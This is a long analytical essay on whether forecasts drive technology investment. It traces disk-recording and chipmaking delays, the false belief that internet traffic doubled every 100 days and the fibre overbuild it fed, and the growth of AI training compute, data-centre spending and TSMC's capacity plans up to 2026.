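A disk stores each bit in a group of tiny magnetic grains. To fit more bits into the same area, engineers have to make the grains smaller, but heat can flip the magnetism of very small grains and erase the data. A more strongly magnetic material holds its state better, but the drive's recording head can't produce a field strong enough to write on it. Heat-assisted recording uses a laser to warm a spot on the disk for about a nanosecond, which makes it easier to write, and then lets it cool.

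The old method therefore had a physical limit, and engineering problems delayed the laser-based method meant to replace it. The laser has to heat an area tens of nanometres wide without wearing out the recording head, and the drive must keep working for years. Seagate demonstrated the new method at a density of one terabit per square inch in 2012 and expected to sell drives that used it later that decade. It shipped small numbers at the end of 2020 and began producing them in volume in 2024.

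In 2014 the disk makers' research consortium also published a roadmap, which reached 10 terabits per square inch by 2025. Seagate's densest drives in 2025 held 3.6 terabytes on each 3.5-inch disk, or about 2 terabits per square inch, and the company planned disks of more than 4 terabytes for 2026. Even those would have only about a quarter of the density the roadmap set for 2025. They would also fall well short of Kryder and Kim's forecast for 2020, which required 7 terabytes on a smaller disk.

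Weaker incentives may have added to the delay. Mergers had left only three disk makers by 2012, so each had less to fear from being late. Laptop makers were switching to flash memory, which took away much of the market for small drives. Large data centres still wanted cheap storage, but manufacturers could partly meet that demand by putting more disks into each drive. Disk makers had not lost faith in heat-assisted recording, since they kept investing in it throughout. We cannot tell how much sooner it would have arrived with more competitors and a growing market.

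### Why some expectations survived a missed date

EUV and heat-assisted recording arrived more than a decade later than early forecasts, but firms kept funding them. In both cases the existing method was becoming harder to improve, engineers could measure their progress, and a firm could profit from the new technology without waiting for the whole industry to adopt it. Under those conditions, a missed date is evidence that the work is harder than investors thought, but little reason to think it will fail.

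Chipmakers stopped expecting 10 GHz processors within a few months in 2004, because each increase in clock speed made the chips hotter and more spending seemed unlikely to solve the problem. They could still make computers faster in other ways, so they dropped the clock-speed target but kept the broader goal, much as people had kept Moore's law accurate by changing what it measured.

Belief in 450-millimetre wafers was fragile because it depended on what each firm thought the others would do. TSMC had learned nothing new about the technology when it withdrew, but its decision made the other firms' investments less likely to pay off. By contrast, Intel's trouble with its 10-nanometre process didn't weaken TSMC's reasons for investing, and even brought it new customers.

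In the growth model, these misses suggest that the feedback strength *k* can vary within an industry. A forecast could draw more money into EUV while the technology was behind schedule, but an equally confident forecast could do almost nothing to raise clock speeds once heat limited them. For larger wafers, *k* could be high while the main firms expected one another to invest, then fall sharply when one left.

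## The belief that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but many people in telecommunications believed it was doubling every 100 days. Their mistake is close to the natural experiment that Biggs describes, because it lets us see the effect of a belief that wasn't true. Companies spent heavily on optical fibre to carry the expected traffic. If expecting growth were enough to produce it, traffic growth should have sped up.

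Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year, because a year contains 3.65 periods of 100 days and 2 to the power of 3.65 is about 12.5. Over two years it grows almost 160-fold, compared with fourfold for traffic that doubles every year.

### Where the figure came from

Until the end of 1994, the US government funded the main American backbone, the long-distance links that join local networks, and published figures for its traffic. Traffic had roughly doubled each year since 1990. It then grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996 combined, doubling every 110 days, so the claim that it doubled every 100 days was nearly right for those two years. In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) attribute this growth to easy-to-use web browsers, customers moving from older online services, more pictures on web pages, and flat-rate pricing, which tripled the time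 people spent online.

Traffic growth slowed in 1997, but executives at UUNET, a large internet provider owned by WorldCom, kept quoting the old rate. Odlyzko (2010) explained in an email to network operators that from 1997 to 2001 two of the executives, Mike O'Dell and John Sidgmore, were mostly talking about capacity rather than traffic, and only about UUNET's own network. Other people took the figure to describe traffic on the whole internet.

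In April 1998, *The Emerging Digital Economy* (US Department of Commerce, 1998) stated as fact that internet traffic had been doubling every 100 days. A few pages later it gave the same figure as an estimate by UUNET. According to *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998), the underlying data went only to the end of 1996. But the Associated Press attributed the figure to "the government", and a month later the newspaper columnist Curt (1998) noted in *Internet Info for Real People* that this was the line people remembered from the report.

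The figure was still circulating in 2000. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and took this as proof that the supply of fibre could not meet demand within the next few years. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* cites both men and says that nobody had produced hard data to support the claim.

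### How Coffman and Odlyzko measured traffic

Internet providers published little about their networks, so AT&T researchers Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko made several rough estimates of US backbone traffic at the end of 1997 and compared them.

Coffman and Odlyzko based one estimate on the public exchange points, where providers pass traffic to one another. These carried about 1,200 terabytes (trillion bytes) a month. They guessed that half of all backbone traffic stayed within one provider's network and that 40 per cent of the rest crossed private connections. If so, the exchange points carried 30 per cent of all traffic, and the total was about 4,000 terabytes a month. They based another estimate on MCI, a provider that reported carrying 170 terabytes a week and was thought to have 20 to 30 per cent of the market. That implied a total of 2,500 to 3,700 terabytes a month.

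As a check, they estimated how much home users could be downloading. About 20 million accounts, each online for 25 hours a month at 5,000 bits a second, would download roughly 1,000 terabytes a month. Offices had more computers than homes, so the total should have been at least 2,000 terabytes.

If market shares stayed about the same, errors in guessing them affect the estimated growth rate less than the estimated level of traffic. MCI had reported 250 terabytes a month in mid-1996 and was carrying about 740 at the end of 1997, a threefold rise in eighteen months, which is close to doubling each year. At the UUNET rate, its traffic would have risen about 45-fold.

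The table compares Coffman and Odlyzko's later estimates with what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

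The ranges are wide, and by "doubling" they meant any growth between 70 and 150 per cent a year. They also had to rely increasingly on data from universities and research networks, because large American providers had stopped releasing reliable figures. Some other estimates were higher. According to Caslon's guide to networks, Larry Roberts, one of the designers of the internet's predecessor, claimed that growth had reached a factor of four in the first half of 2001, which Odlyzko questioned. But even traffic that grows fourfold in a year doubles only every six months. By the end of 2000 the popular figure was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand, far more than these disagreements could account for.

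### Why so few people checked

Public information was enough to show that something was wrong with the claim. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17 million-fold. Each of 500 million users would have been receiving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most of them had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day.

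Sidgmore had given an earlier clue in a 1998 interview, when he said that each year WorldCom's internet revenue was about doubling and the bandwidth of UUNET's links was growing tenfold. Coffman and Odlyzko pointed out at the time that UUNET had not cut its prices by anything like a factor of five, so both statements could be true only if something unusual was happening to the network.

*Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences* (Odlyzko, 2010) argues that gullibility is the main cause of investment bubbles, and that the authorities who might stop them are often among the most gullible. Odlyzko then asked network operators what they had believed during the boom. Their replies, described in his summary on internet traffic growth myths (Odlyzko, 2010), suggest that gullibility is only part of the explanation. Newcomers at small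 providers tended to take the 100-day figure seriously, since some had seen their own traffic grow that fast. Experienced engineers at large networks were sure by the late 1990s that it was false, but they didn't say so in public.

Some of them kept quiet out of loyalty to a small professional group. One provider, Genuity, decided that contradicting the figure would make the company look as if it was losing market share. The figure was also useful inside companies, because managers who thought the internet was growing explosively were less likely to examine an expansion plan closely.

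Odlyzko saw this himself at AT&T, whose internet division was telling customers at the end of 2000 that traffic grew tenfold a year. He persuaded its staff that traffic was actually doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold, so its market share was doubling, when they had thought it was shrinking by half or more. Many of them seemed disappointed. Arguing that they were falling behind had helped them get money from the rest of the company.

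So the competition mechanism worked here without any real race, because AT&T's internet division felt pressure to catch up with a market that was growing more slowly than the division itself.

### The fibre build-out and the collapse

Around 1990, telephone companies and most of their suppliers expected traffic to grow at about the rate of voice calls, roughly 10 per cent a year. They saw no need for equipment that multiplies a fibre's capacity by sending several colours of light down it at once. By the end of the decade new companies were selling such equipment, older suppliers were rushing to match them, and new carriers were building national networks. Coffman and Odlyzko credit hundreds of technical advances, but think the greatest single factor was perhaps the belief that traffic was growing explosively.

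Perry (2010), replying to Odlyzko on the operators' mailing list, explained that such a number leads senior managers and investors to expect that the equipment they have just paid for will soon need replacing. Fibre and internet companies also gave each other confidence. According to ClickZ, the sight of carriers laying cable made online businesses' promises more credible, while the traffic figure made the carriers' plans look sensible.

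Odlyzko later put the cost of unnecessary networks at $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere, according to an article in *The Economist* quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003). Not all of this overbuilding was due to the traffic figure. Carriers would probably have built too much even with better data, because Congress had opened American telecommunications to more competition in 1996 and rising share prices made money easy to raise.

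The exact share of capacity that went unused is hard to determine. Much of the fibre was dark, meaning nobody had connected the equipment to send light through it, and carriers often used only a few of the possible colours of light on the rest. AboveNet, the one large American provider that published detailed statistics, used 18 per cent of its long-distance capacity on average in March 1999 and 10 per cent in April 2001. Some of this slack was deliberate, since a link with spare capacity responds faster.

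Telecommunications shares crashed in 2000. Coffman and Odlyzko found no sign that traffic growth had suddenly slowed, which was one explanation given at the time. Internet traffic at the Australian carrier Telstra, for example, almost exactly doubled each year from November 1997 to November 2000. They concluded that shares fell because investors had realised how far the capacity in place and under construction exceeded demand. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, though it had also been hiding billions of dollars of costs through accounting fraud.

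### Why more capacity did not bring more traffic

The belief could be self-fulfilling only if companies that expected more traffic built more capacity, and the new capacity then attracted enough paying traffic to justify its cost. Companies did build capacity on a huge scale. In 1995 the writer George Gilder forecast that the bandwidth in use would triple every year, and Gray (1999), in *What Next?*, judged that forecast too pessimistic so far.

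Capacity had been a constraint for a while. Several operators told Odlyzko that traffic slowed in 1997 partly because suppliers could not deliver equipment and local telephone companies were slow to provide lines. While the 100-day figure was still true, it had pushed suppliers to work faster. The shortage then led to a burst of building in 1997 and 1998, which made the figure seem more credible just as it stopped being true.

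Once there was enough capacity, adding more had little effect on traffic. In May 1998 the British academic network JANET doubled the capacity of its link to the United States and announced that usage had risen quickly, but its own statistics show that traffic rose by less than a third. The Swiss academic network tripled the capacity of its congested American link at the end of 1998. Traffic grew faster for a short time, then returned to its usual growth rate. Over almost five years, capacity grew by 165 per cent a year and traffic by 88 per cent. Coffman and Odlyzko accept the industry's saying that if you build a network, users will fill it, but add that this won't happen immediately.

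One reason is that long-distance fibre and fast local lines are complementary goods. A home user with a slow modem gains little from a faster backbone, and at the end of 1999 only about 3 million American households had broadband. Households that switched downloaded five to ten times as much, so faster local lines would have helped to fill the fibre. But the crash ruined many of the companies installing those lines.

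Traffic was also a poor guide to revenue. Basic internet connections brought in less than $25 billion in the United States in 2000, when the telephone industry as a whole earned about $300 billion. Mobile phones generated only a small fraction as much traffic as the internet but more than twice as much revenue. Even if traffic had grown much faster, carriers might not have earned enough to repay their debts.

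In the growth model, these cases suggest that the feedback strength *k* was high for capacity and close to zero for traffic. Traffic doubled yearly both in the early 1990s, when the industry expected slow growth, and from 1997 to 2000, when it expected traffic to grow twelvefold a year. The comparison is imperfect because growth might have slowed in the later period without the boom. Internet start-ups spent investors' money filling the network with content, and when they failed, some businesses' traffic began to double only every eighteen months to two years. The belief probably increased traffic somewhat, but not nearly enough to make the forecast true.

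### Whether later use fulfilled the forecast

Some people defend the build-out on the grounds that the fibre was eventually useful. Bankruptcy wiped out much of the debt, new owners got the cables cheaply, and low prices for long-distance capacity helped services that need a lot of it, such as online video. YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming in 2007.

Suppose a carrier at the start of 1998 had built enough capacity for two years of traffic doubling every 100 days. With traffic doubling once a year instead, the network would not have filled until 2005, more than seven years later. In 2001 Coffman and Odlyzko expected supply and demand to come roughly into balance within a few years. The cable would still be usable after seven years, but the electronics at each end would be out of date, and a company with interest to pay usually can't wait that long.

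This doesn't count as late fulfilment, because the forecast was about a rate of growth and traffic never returned to that rate. Ordinary growth would eventually have filled a large network whatever people believed in 1998, and carriers could have laid the cable when they needed it. Cheap fibre may still have brought some video services forward by a few years. If so, the mistake had a real benefit, paid for largely by the investors who lost their money.

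### The comparison with AI data centres

In 2025 and 2026, analysts often compared AI data centres with the fibre build-out. Those who agree with the comparison point out that companies are again building ahead of revenue, based on demand forecasts that come partly from the firms selling the equipment. Those who reject it reply that much of the fibre went unused, whereas AI companies use new chips almost immediately, and that the largest buyers have profits from other businesses. Others think a surplus of AI chips would be worse than a surplus of fibre, because chips lose most of their value within several years, while cables last for decades.

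The reply about dark fibre is weaker than it looks. A busy chip may be running research or a free service, and internet traffic also grew quickly without earning enough to pay for the fibre. A stronger objection is that extra fibre did not improve websites, while AI companies can use extra chips to train better models. If those models attract paying customers in time, spending based on an overestimate of demand could raise demand in a way that laying cable did not.

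## Spending on AI training compute since 2018

The case that AI data centres differ from fibre rests partly on scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its training compute. People use "scaling" to mean both this relation and the growth in the amount of compute that companies buy. That growth results from companies' decisions, which they may have made for reasons other than scaling laws.

### The formulas

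A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss measures how badly it does this, so a lower loss is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes at OpenAI and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as training compute increased:

loss = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

*C* is training compute and *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of about 11 per cent. This assumes that developers divide the compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. The curve fitted the results as compute increased about 100-million-fold, though the researchers expected it to flatten eventually.

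Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for model size and data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that a fault in the fitting had distorted the constants, and re-estimated them:

loss = 1.817 + 482 / *N*^0.348 + 2,085 / *D*^0.366

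*N* is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their method by building a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.97. Making *N* and *D* ten times larger would take a hundred times as much compute and lower the loss to 1.89. That is a fall of only 4 per cent, but no amount of compute can remove the formula's first term, and the rest of the loss falls by more than half. Neither formula measures what a lower loss is worth to customers, so a company can't use either one alone to decide whether to pay for it.

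Early advice based on these formulas clearly influenced developers' plans, but following it did not make it correct. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more data. Many developers took this approach, training ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Chinchilla then beat Gopher, which was four times larger and had used about the same compute. By the corrected formula, a model with a better balance of size and data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

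### The growth in training compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, and 300,000-fold over the whole period. OpenAI attributed this growth mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It gave several reasons why the trend might continue, including the precedent of other exponential trends in computing.

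All of this growth came before Kaplan and colleagues published their formula, so the formula cannot have caused it. OpenAI also found that training compute doubled only about every two years between 1959 and 2012, and that booms and slumps in enthusiasm for AI seemed to have little effect on it. Excitement may not raise compute much until researchers have methods that can use it.

If many people expected training compute to keep growing tenfold a year after 2018, their expectations didn't sustain that growth. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) discussed how soon experiments growing at that rate would become unaffordable. A later forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings.

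Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, had far more data and found a milder slowdown, to growth of about 4.2 times a year after 2018. That estimate leaves out two game-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of compute before the slowdown. Including them lowers the later rate to 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments used only a small part of the compute available, so developers could expand them quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters of chips. In the growth model, this would mean that developers reached a supply constraint.

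According to the latest edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, from November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI has divided the growth since 2018 into three parts. These parts multiply together, so the shares in the table below are calculated from their logarithms.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
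|---|---|---|
| More chips in each run | 1.69 times | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |

AI developers decide how many chips to use and for how long, while the speed of the chips depends on chipmakers. In the short run, developers' own expectations could therefore have caused at most about three-quarters of the growth in training compute. The share must be smaller than that, because developers would have bought some of that compute whatever trend they expected.

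Estimates based on cost give a similar split. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training a leading model grows 3.5 times a year, a figure that covers both more chips and longer runs, while the performance that a dollar buys has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth in training compute of 5.2 times a year, and spending again accounts for about three-quarters of it. An earlier estimate, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), put the growth in cost at 2.4 times a year since 2016. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of these machines doubled every nine months and their cost doubled every year, which also gives spending a share of about three-quarters.

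Of the three factors in the table, the length of training runs will probably stop growing first. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI judges that runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions. The other two factors alone would make training compute grow only about 2.4 times a year, unless companies added chips faster. Money also limits growth. If costs keep growing 3.5 times a year, the successor to a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost over $4 billion in three years.

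### GPT-5 and the break in the trend

OpenAI's models departed from the trend in 2025. Each whole-number GPT model had used about a hundred times more training compute than the previous one. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

Developers first pre-train a model to predict text, then post-train it to get better at answering questions and solving problems. Until 2024 they typically used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New post-training methods then let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now cut pre-training to $20 million and keep post-training at $2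 million.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more time, data and experiments than OpenAI could spare. Its rival Anthropic was ahead in coding, and Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he thought OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models and saw this as a disaster. Competition led OpenAI to use less compute in its main model, because a smaller model would be ready sooner.

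OpenAI's total spending still rose. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025, including experiments as well as final training runs. These figures are uncertain because they rely on projections reported in the press. They suggest that OpenAI treated the hundredfold step as a method it could drop when another gave better results, but still expected more compute to be useful.

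The fivefold trend does not show this break because it is an average since 2020 and counts the largest runs, whether or not they produced the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of five times a year would have produced a more than fiftyfold increase. Epoch AI expected the slower period to end soon because post-training compute was growing fast enough to become a large part of the total. After that, developers could increase it only by making the whole run larger.

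### What the largest buyers spend

Capital spending on data centres is much larger than spending on training, and most of that capital spending serves purposes other than training. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute for research, training and answering users. The leading developers together probably used less than half.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft do much of the buying. Comparisons drawn from their accounts in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) suggest that they spent about $250 billion in 2024. The Financial Times put the 2025 total at $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how the companies' plans for 2026 changed during the year.

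| | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend about a trillion dollars in 2027. Bank of America estimates up to $1.16 trillion for the largest data centre companies, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). OpenAI, which rents most of its compute from other companies, has projected that it will spend $121 billion on compute by 2028, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

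### The reasons executives give

Executives usually cite existing demand first. In October 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that customers who spend on AI also buy more of Amazon's ordinary cloud services, which rent out computing over the internet. Cloud revenue is growing quickly at all three companies that sell such services, as the third-quarter 2026 figures below show. The figures come from Fitzgerald, Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* and ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

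| | Cloud revenue | Growth over a year | Growth in capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $46 billion | 39% | 118% |
| Google | $31 billion | 103% | 114% |
| Microsoft | $33 billion | 48% | about 30% |

Observed demand alone, without forecasts, could explain Microsoft's spending and perhaps Google's. It explains Amazon's less well, because capital spending on Amazon's cloud business, which excludes its warehouses, rose by 102 per cent, more than twice as fast as that business's revenue.

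Jassy's other reason was his forecast that cloud revenue would grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, slightly faster than its recent growth. Meta relied on a trend even more openly. Its AI app Muse costs a great deal to run, but Meta expected to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta thought it highly likely that efficiency would keep improving quickly for another few years, and that the app would become very profitable if it did.

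A third reason is fear of falling behind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was far greater than the risk of overinvesting, partly because Google could find other uses for spare capacity. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but being too slow would be worse.

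This argument can justify a lot of spending even when a company has little confidence in the forecast. Suppose an idle data centre would cost a company $10 billion, and lacking one when customers arrive would cost it $40 billion. Building then makes sense if the chance of strong demand is above 20 per cent, so a company that lowered its estimate from 70 to 40 per cent would still build. Large capital plans are therefore weak evidence that executives are sure of the trend, and a moderate loss of confidence may not change the plans.

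The companies' behaviour also suggests that they would lose a lot by waiting. In the earlier example of a firm choosing when to buy one machine, waiting a year was worthwhile if the next model would be more than a third better. The performance per dollar of AI chips has been improving by 49 per cent a year, yet the companies keep buying. The example assumed that a firm that waited a year would lose only a year's use of the machine, but an AI company may also permanently lose customers to a rival.

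The stated reasons call for some caution because executives give them mostly to shareholders, who would rather hear about customer demand than about a race with rivals. The reasons also overlap, since a company fears its rivals' larger models only if it believes that more compute makes models better.

### When investors lost confidence

In January 2025 many investors suddenly began to doubt that AI would need as many chips as they had expected. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for R1's base model at only about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17 per cent of its market value, or nearly $600 billion.

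The large buyers published their next spending plans within two weeks. Meta kept its 2025 plan of $60–65 billion, announced just before the fall, and Microsoft kept its plan of $80 billion for its financial year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced about $75 billion, up from $52.5 billion in 2024, and Amazon announced about $100 billion, up from $83 billion. The four plans totaled roughly $320 billion, and by the end of the year the companies had spent about $90 billion more than that.

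Investors and buyers drew different conclusions from the same news. If a given result takes less compute, a company can buy fewer chips, or it can sell more AI at a lower price and use the savings to train better models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly argued that people would use AI much more as it became cheaper. OpenAI made a similar choice later that year, training GPT-5 with less compute while raising its total spending.

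The episode shows that the plans did not depend on investors' confidence from week to week, but not what the companies would have done if they had lost confidence themselves. They had also already ordered much of the equipment and could pay for it out of profits from advertising, software and retail.

Access to finance hardly mattered to the large technology companies in early 2025, but by late 2026 it could affect how much they built. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon's combined free cash flow (what remains of the cash from operations after capital spending) fell from $36 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45 billion a year later. Those three companies, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. In *The finances of AI*, an August 2026 study of Anthropic, however, Epoch AI considers financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

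Investors reacted badly to that quarter's results. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day, a record fall for its shares, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). All four companies had largely kept their plans for 2026, and Amazon and Google had said they would spend considerably more in 2027. These announcements came before the fall in share prices and helped to cause it so, unlike the DeepSeek episode, they don't test whether the companies' spending now depends on investors. The plans that the companies publish in early 2027 will be better evidence.

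### Whether the forecasts came first

If forecasts drove the growth in compute, spending should rise after influential forecasts, whereas growth in response to results would follow successful models and rising revenue.

GPT-3 is the best case for a forecast coming before the spending. Kaplan and colleagues published their formula in January 2020, and in May OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which used more compute than any earlier language model. Several people worked on both the formula and GPT-3. They had measured how larger models improved and could expect a still larger one to do better, so the formula very likely helped to justify the cost. Even so, the formula summarized results from smaller models that had already been trained.

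The largest jump across the industry came in 2023, when the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold following the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The scaling formula had been public for almost three years when ChatGPT came out, and it had not caused a comparable rise. Some of the jump came from Nvidia's much faster new chip, but companies bought so many of these chips because they had seen what the models could do and how many people wanted to use them.

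Growth in new capacity has since slowed to about 2.5 times a year. Capability forecasts did not become more modest in the same period, which also suggests that forecasts alone don't set the pace of purchases.

Revenue rose after the products came out. Epoch AI found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew more than ninefold in 2023 and 2024. *More Compute, More Revenue* reports figures from OpenAI's finance chief showing that the company's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $20 billion in 2025, while its compute grew 9.5 times. Press reports in the second half of 2026, based on unnamed sources, put annualised revenue near $70 billion at OpenAI and above $65 billion at Anthropic.

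OpenAI's figures fit two explanations equally well. Rising sales may have paid for more compute, or more compute may have increased sales by improving the models and letting OpenAI serve more people. Probably both happened. The figures also make it harder to separate the effects of results from those of expectations, because someone who sees revenue grow tenfold will forecast more growth. In the growth model, for example, a new manufacturing method raised growth by 5 points directly and by another 7.5 as firms came to expect more growth. ChatGPT may have had a similar effect on AI, but the order of events can't show how much of that effect came from expectations.

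Long construction times make the order even harder to establish. A very large data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that builds one in response to today's demand is also counting on demand two years from now.

### A response to returns or a shared bet

On one view, companies are buying more computing power because its price is falling and the products made with it are selling, so theories of self-fulfilling expectations aren't needed to explain the spending. OpenAI trained a smaller model when a different method gave better returns, and purchases of computing power jumped after ChatGPT showed that people wanted the product. Executives use forecasts, as they would in any business where equipment lasts for years, but they correct them against sales.

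Others think companies are spending before their own sales justify it because they all expect the same trend and fear missing it. The gap between Amazon's capital spending and its cloud revenue, Meta's reliance on future efficiency and the amount being spent all fit this view. At Google, about 65 per cent of spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and network equipment with a useful life of six years, and the rest goes on data centres that last between seven and 40 years. If the other companies divide their money in the same way and the buildings last 20 years on average, the $730 billion planned for 2026 will cost them about $90 billion a year in depreciation for the next six years. That excludes electricity, staff and interest, as well as depreciation on their spending in 2025 and 2027.

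OpenAI and Anthropic together have sales of perhaps $135 billion a year, which looks like enough to cover a cost of that size, but both firms have other bills to pay and only part of the money reaches the four companies. The big buyers also earn money from other cloud customers and use AI in their own products. They need revenue to keep growing fast for several more years, even if not every forecast has to come true.

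The first view explains the period up to about 2025 well, since spending followed popular products and the buyers could pay for it out of profits. The second view has become more plausible for 2026 and 2027, because spending at two of the three cloud companies is growing faster than their cloud revenue, and free cash flow at three of the four large buyers has turned negative. Buyers therefore have to rely on forecasts to justify the spending that current revenue and cash flow don't support.

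The failed move to 450-millimetre wafers required the whole industry to adopt them, but a company can use its own data centre whatever its rivals do. If a rival stopped building, the others might even gain customers. The coordination effect between buyers is therefore weak, and competition more likely explains why their planned spending rises together. Each buyer depends much more on the AI developers who rent its capacity, so a loss of confidence in OpenAI or Anthropic would probably reduce spending more than another buyer's withdrawal would.

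## How chip, memory and power suppliers respond to AI demand forecasts

Large technology companies plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, but they can buy only what their suppliers have prepared to make. Factories and power plants take years to build, so suppliers must invest before anyone knows whether the forecast demand will arrive. If suppliers expect less growth than their customers do, their lower expectations limit how much gets built.

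### TSMC's change of mind

TSMC makes advanced chips for most companies that design AI processors, including Nvidia and AMD. In the winter of 2023–24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Asian chipmakers for far more capacity than they were planning. According to a New York Times report that SemiWiki reproduces, he told TSMC that his vision would cost $7 trillion, take many years and include 36 new chip factories. TSMC's executives thought even a few extra factories would be extremely risky. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC execs allegedly dismissed Sam Altman as ‘podcasting bro’* notes that the Times relied on nine unnamed people close to the talks. OpenAI denied ever considering projects worth trillions of dollars and said it was exploring ones worth hundreds of billions.

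TSMC's retired founder, Morris Chang, had also heard of requests for three, five or ten factories. TechPowerUp quotes him as saying he could hardly believe them. He expected the true need to lie between tens of thousands of wafers, about what one large factory can process in a month, and tens of factories.

TSMC's spending shows when its expectations changed.

| Year | Capital spending (billions of dollars) |
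|---|---|
| 2023 | about 30 |
| 2024 | 29.8 |
| 2025 | 40.9 |
| 2026, planned in January | 52–56 |
| 2026, planned in July and October | 60–64 |
| 2027, analysts' estimates in October 2026 | 75–90 |

Spending was flat in 2024, the year after the jump in sales of AI chips, and then more than doubled in two years. TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) records that in January 2026 the company's chief executive, C.C. Wei, was still "very nervous" about whether the demand was real. He said investing so much without care would be a "big disaster". He had spent three or four months questioning the cloud companies that buy his customers' chips. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked their finances and found the companies "very rich".

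These checks could show that buyers had money and that AI had paid off for them so far, but not how many chips they would want in 2029. When an analyst asked whether the boom could last several more years, Wei said that he did not know, but that AI looked as if it might be endless.

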